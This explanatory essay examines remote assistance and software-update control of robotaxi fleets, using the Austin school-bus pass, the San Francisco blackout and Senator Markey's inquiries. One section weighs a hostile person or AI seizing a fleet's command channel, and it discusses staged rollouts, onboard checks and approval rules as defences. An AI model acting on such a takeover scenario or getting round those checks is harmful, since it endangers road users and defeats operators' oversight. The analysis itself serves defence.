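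A software update usually takes longer to arrive than other commands, but it can change much more. The other commands set where a car may go or when it must stop, while an update can alter how the car assesses everything it encounters. Cruise's fix after the bus collision took two days, and Waymo needed 12 days to install its school-bus fix. Waymo's fix for the blackout, which reduces requests for confirmation at dark signals, was in place within six weeks. The car still decides when to cross, but it now uses the updated software to do so.

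### What remote staff may tell one car

Remote assistance works on one car at a time. Waymo's agents do jobs ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the car may reject their advice. In his letter to Senator Markey, McNamara cited a video in which an agent suggests a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that path.

Waymo has one tool that goes beyond advice. If a car has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. McNamara wrote in February 2026 that agents had never used the tool outside training.

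Cruise gave its staff more authority. Its remote operators could steer stopped cars to the side of the road, according to WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022), although they lost this ability during the outage of May 18, 2022. Interiano and executives at other companies described their own arrangements to Markey:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Main limit |
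|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; move a stopped car onto a shoulder | The car may reject advice; 2 mph for the shoulder tool |
| Cruise, in 2022 | Steer a stopped car to the roadside | Needs a working connection |
| Tesla | Drive a car remotely | Up to 10 mph, starting from a standstill |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | The car decides whether and how to follow |
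| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve those the car proposes | No access to steering, brakes or speed |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | No remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator |

A slow connection matters most when a person is driving the car remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff may drive at up to 10 mph, gave the office no figure for its delay.

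California's new regulations follow the industry standard in defining remote drivers and remote assistants separately. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that the test should be whether the person's decision can hurt someone, not whether they have a remote steering wheel. His example is deciding whether a car may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian.

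Waymo's staff have made that kind of decision. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, the car stopped in its lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB. The student had minor injuries and had already walked to the curb. McNamara, however, wrote that Waymo's cars are generally designed to pull over after a collision whether or not staff have confirmed it. The software may treat collisions with pedestrians as an exception, which would be wise after the Cruise dragging, but he didn't mention one.

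### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an Austin school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", an agent in Novi replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

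Markey's staff wrote that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. They also wondered whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered old information. Licensing probably doesn't explain the case, because the agent was in Michigan and the half of Waymo's agents who hold foreign licenses work in the Philippines. A slow connection probably doesn't either, because a message takes a fraction of a second to reach Waymo's American centers, and the Waymo stood still long enough for several vehicles to pass the bus.

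The case shows a limit to the car's ability to reject advice. A car can check a proposed path against its sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist. But this car had sent a query about the bus because its own assessment was uncertain, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. The road past the bus may well have looked clear, since the danger was that a child might cross it. The car would have needed a rule to stay stopped whenever its own evidence conflicted with the agent's answer, which would have caused only a short delay here.

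The mistake affected one car. Nothing the NTSB has published suggests that the agent could have sent the same answer to the rest of the fleet.

### From shared failure to hostile control

Some officials and researchers worry that someone could cause such failures on purpose. The argument is that the cars share a command channel, and whoever controls it could make them all stop or drive harmfully. A hostile person or AI could use a fleet as a weapon.

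The cars in a fleet almost certainly share a channel through which the company can command them. Waymo used one to park its San Francisco fleet during the blackout and to clear its cars from freeways in five metropolitan areas in a day. A company can't simply remove this link, because California requires operators to certify that their driverless cars have two-way communication with remote staff, as Smith told WIRED in 2022. The companies describe something more complicated than a single channel, however. Waymo's agents, for example, can use only the features they are certified for, and access to a remote assistance account is different from access to the software every car runs.

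This distinction weakens the best-known official version of the argument. In February 2026, Markey wrote to seven companies that hostile actors who seized an overseas remote assistance center might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (MLex, *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators*, 2026). Another politician, Carter, asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's staff in the Philippines, partly on national security grounds, according to The Star.

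McNamara's account contradicts Markey's scenario on almost every point. It says that agents only answer requests from cars, and that the 35 or so on duty in the Philippines can't use the 2 mph tool. If this is accurate, intruders at such a center could mislead some cars, one after another, but could not drive thousands. They could also stop answering requests, which might leave cars waiting in the road as they did during the blackout. The danger to the whole fleet comes from the systems that distribute software, maps and operating limits, which Markey's questions about remote staff barely covered.

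For those systems, the episodes show that the company can change every car's behavior, but not that an outsider could. Waymo says it encrypts the links to its cars and verifies who is using them, and nobody has publicly attributed any of the episodes in San Francisco or Phoenix to an intruder. When California first approved driverless cars for public use, it required companies to certify defenses against "false vehicle control commands", Paez reported for the news site Inverse. Waymo's McNamara endorsed a Commerce Department rule on security risks from foreign vehicle technology, and declined to give Markey the company's internal procedures partly because he considered disclosing them a national security risk.

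There is good evidence that a fleet-wide change could cause harm by stopping cars. During the blackout, a stopped car held up an ambulance without anyone intending it. In Vivek and colleagues' model of Manhattan, a hacker also does damage without steering any cars.

Some evidence also suggests that an operator could make a fleet drive dangerously. Waymo's school-bus defect came from an ordinary update, so an update can make an entire fleet more dangerous even when the company is trying to make it safer. This doesn't show that someone could make the cars chase pedestrians, because the defect appeared only around certain stopped buses and the cars still braked for other things. A deliberate change could be far worse than an accidental one, but it would also have to get past people and tests meant to catch it. None of the episodes showed whether those defenses would stop an intruder.

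The argument is therefore sound as a description of what someone who controlled the software could do, but much weaker as a prediction, because the chance of anyone gaining that control is unknown. The same is true if the attacker is an AI rather than a hostile person, since an AI would need the same access.

### Staged updates, onboard checks and human approval

A company can install new software on a few cars first, as Cruise did after the dragging crash, to catch a harmful change before it reaches the rest. McNamara wrote that Waymo checks every release to confirm that its cars refuse unsafe paths. These precautions work well against faults that appear quickly. But the first violation in Waymo's school-bus recall came a month after the faulty release, so a month-long staged rollout could have ended before anyone noticed the fault. Someone who made a harmful change deliberately would have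 reason to hide its effects during the trial.

Some commands also have to skip this stage to be useful. Waymo imposed new flood limits on its whole fleet the same day Salado Creek swept away one of its cars. Moving that fast would be much riskier for a change to how the cars brake than for a flood limit, because a mistaken limit mostly keeps cars off roads they could have used.

The car checks the instructions it receives, but the check that rejects a bad path is part of the car's software, so a person who could replace that software might be able to remove the check. Interiano wrote that Aurora designed its trucks not to allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so that neither staff nor "external actors" could drive one from a distance. May Mobility and Zoox made similar claims. These claims strongly address the fear of remote driving, but the companies were answering questions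 about remote assistance. To protect against someone replacing the software, the car would need a safeguard that an ordinary update can't change, such as a separate emergency braking system with its own approval process.

Human approval would help if the car waited for it and the person had enough information. In the dragging incident, Cruise staff saw a three-second video only after the car had begun to pull over, according to Fortune (2024), so they had no chance to object. The cars waited for an answer in Austin and during the blackout, but the Austin agent gave the wrong one and the blackout answers came too late.

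These cases are weaker evidence of how a fleet-wide command is approved. An agent has seconds to judge a street scene, whereas engineers can take days over a release, and a company can require several of them to agree. Requiring several approvals would make it harder for one dishonest employee, or someone using one stolen account, to change every car. Waymo treats its internal procedures as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many people must approve such a command.

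### Stopping and repairing a fleet quickly

Central control also gives the public a protection it lacks with human drivers. A robotaxi company can take its cars off freeways in a day or change how every one of them predicts a bus's movements, while nobody could correct a bad habit shared by a thousand taxi drivers within a week. During the blackout, Mayor Lurie had to call only Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the streets. According to Axios, he said afterwards that the city also needed a direct line to the company during such events.

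Removing the command channel would be a poor response to the risk of hostile control. Accidental defects have already led to at least a dozen recalls, while a hostile takeover of a robotaxi fleet remains hypothetical. Without remote updates, a defect like the one that made cars pass school buses would stay in each car until a mechanic reached it.

A fleet-wide repair can fall short, though. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December 2025 recall did not completely fix the school-bus problem. A stop command can also do harm if the cars obey it in the wrong place. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman said after the blackout, as quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. An operator also can't command cars it has lost contact with, as happened to Cruise in May 2022.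 An intruder who locked a company out of its own systems could leave it in the same position, with crews having to move cars one by one.

Commands should be easier or harder to give depending on the damage they could do. An order to park or avoid an area should take very few steps, since delay can do harm and a false order would mostly cause disruption. A change to how the cars drive should need more people and more time. San Francisco's request to connect its emergency warnings directly to Waymo's software fits the first category. The connection would save minutes at a fire, but remove the Waymo employee who might notice a false warning.
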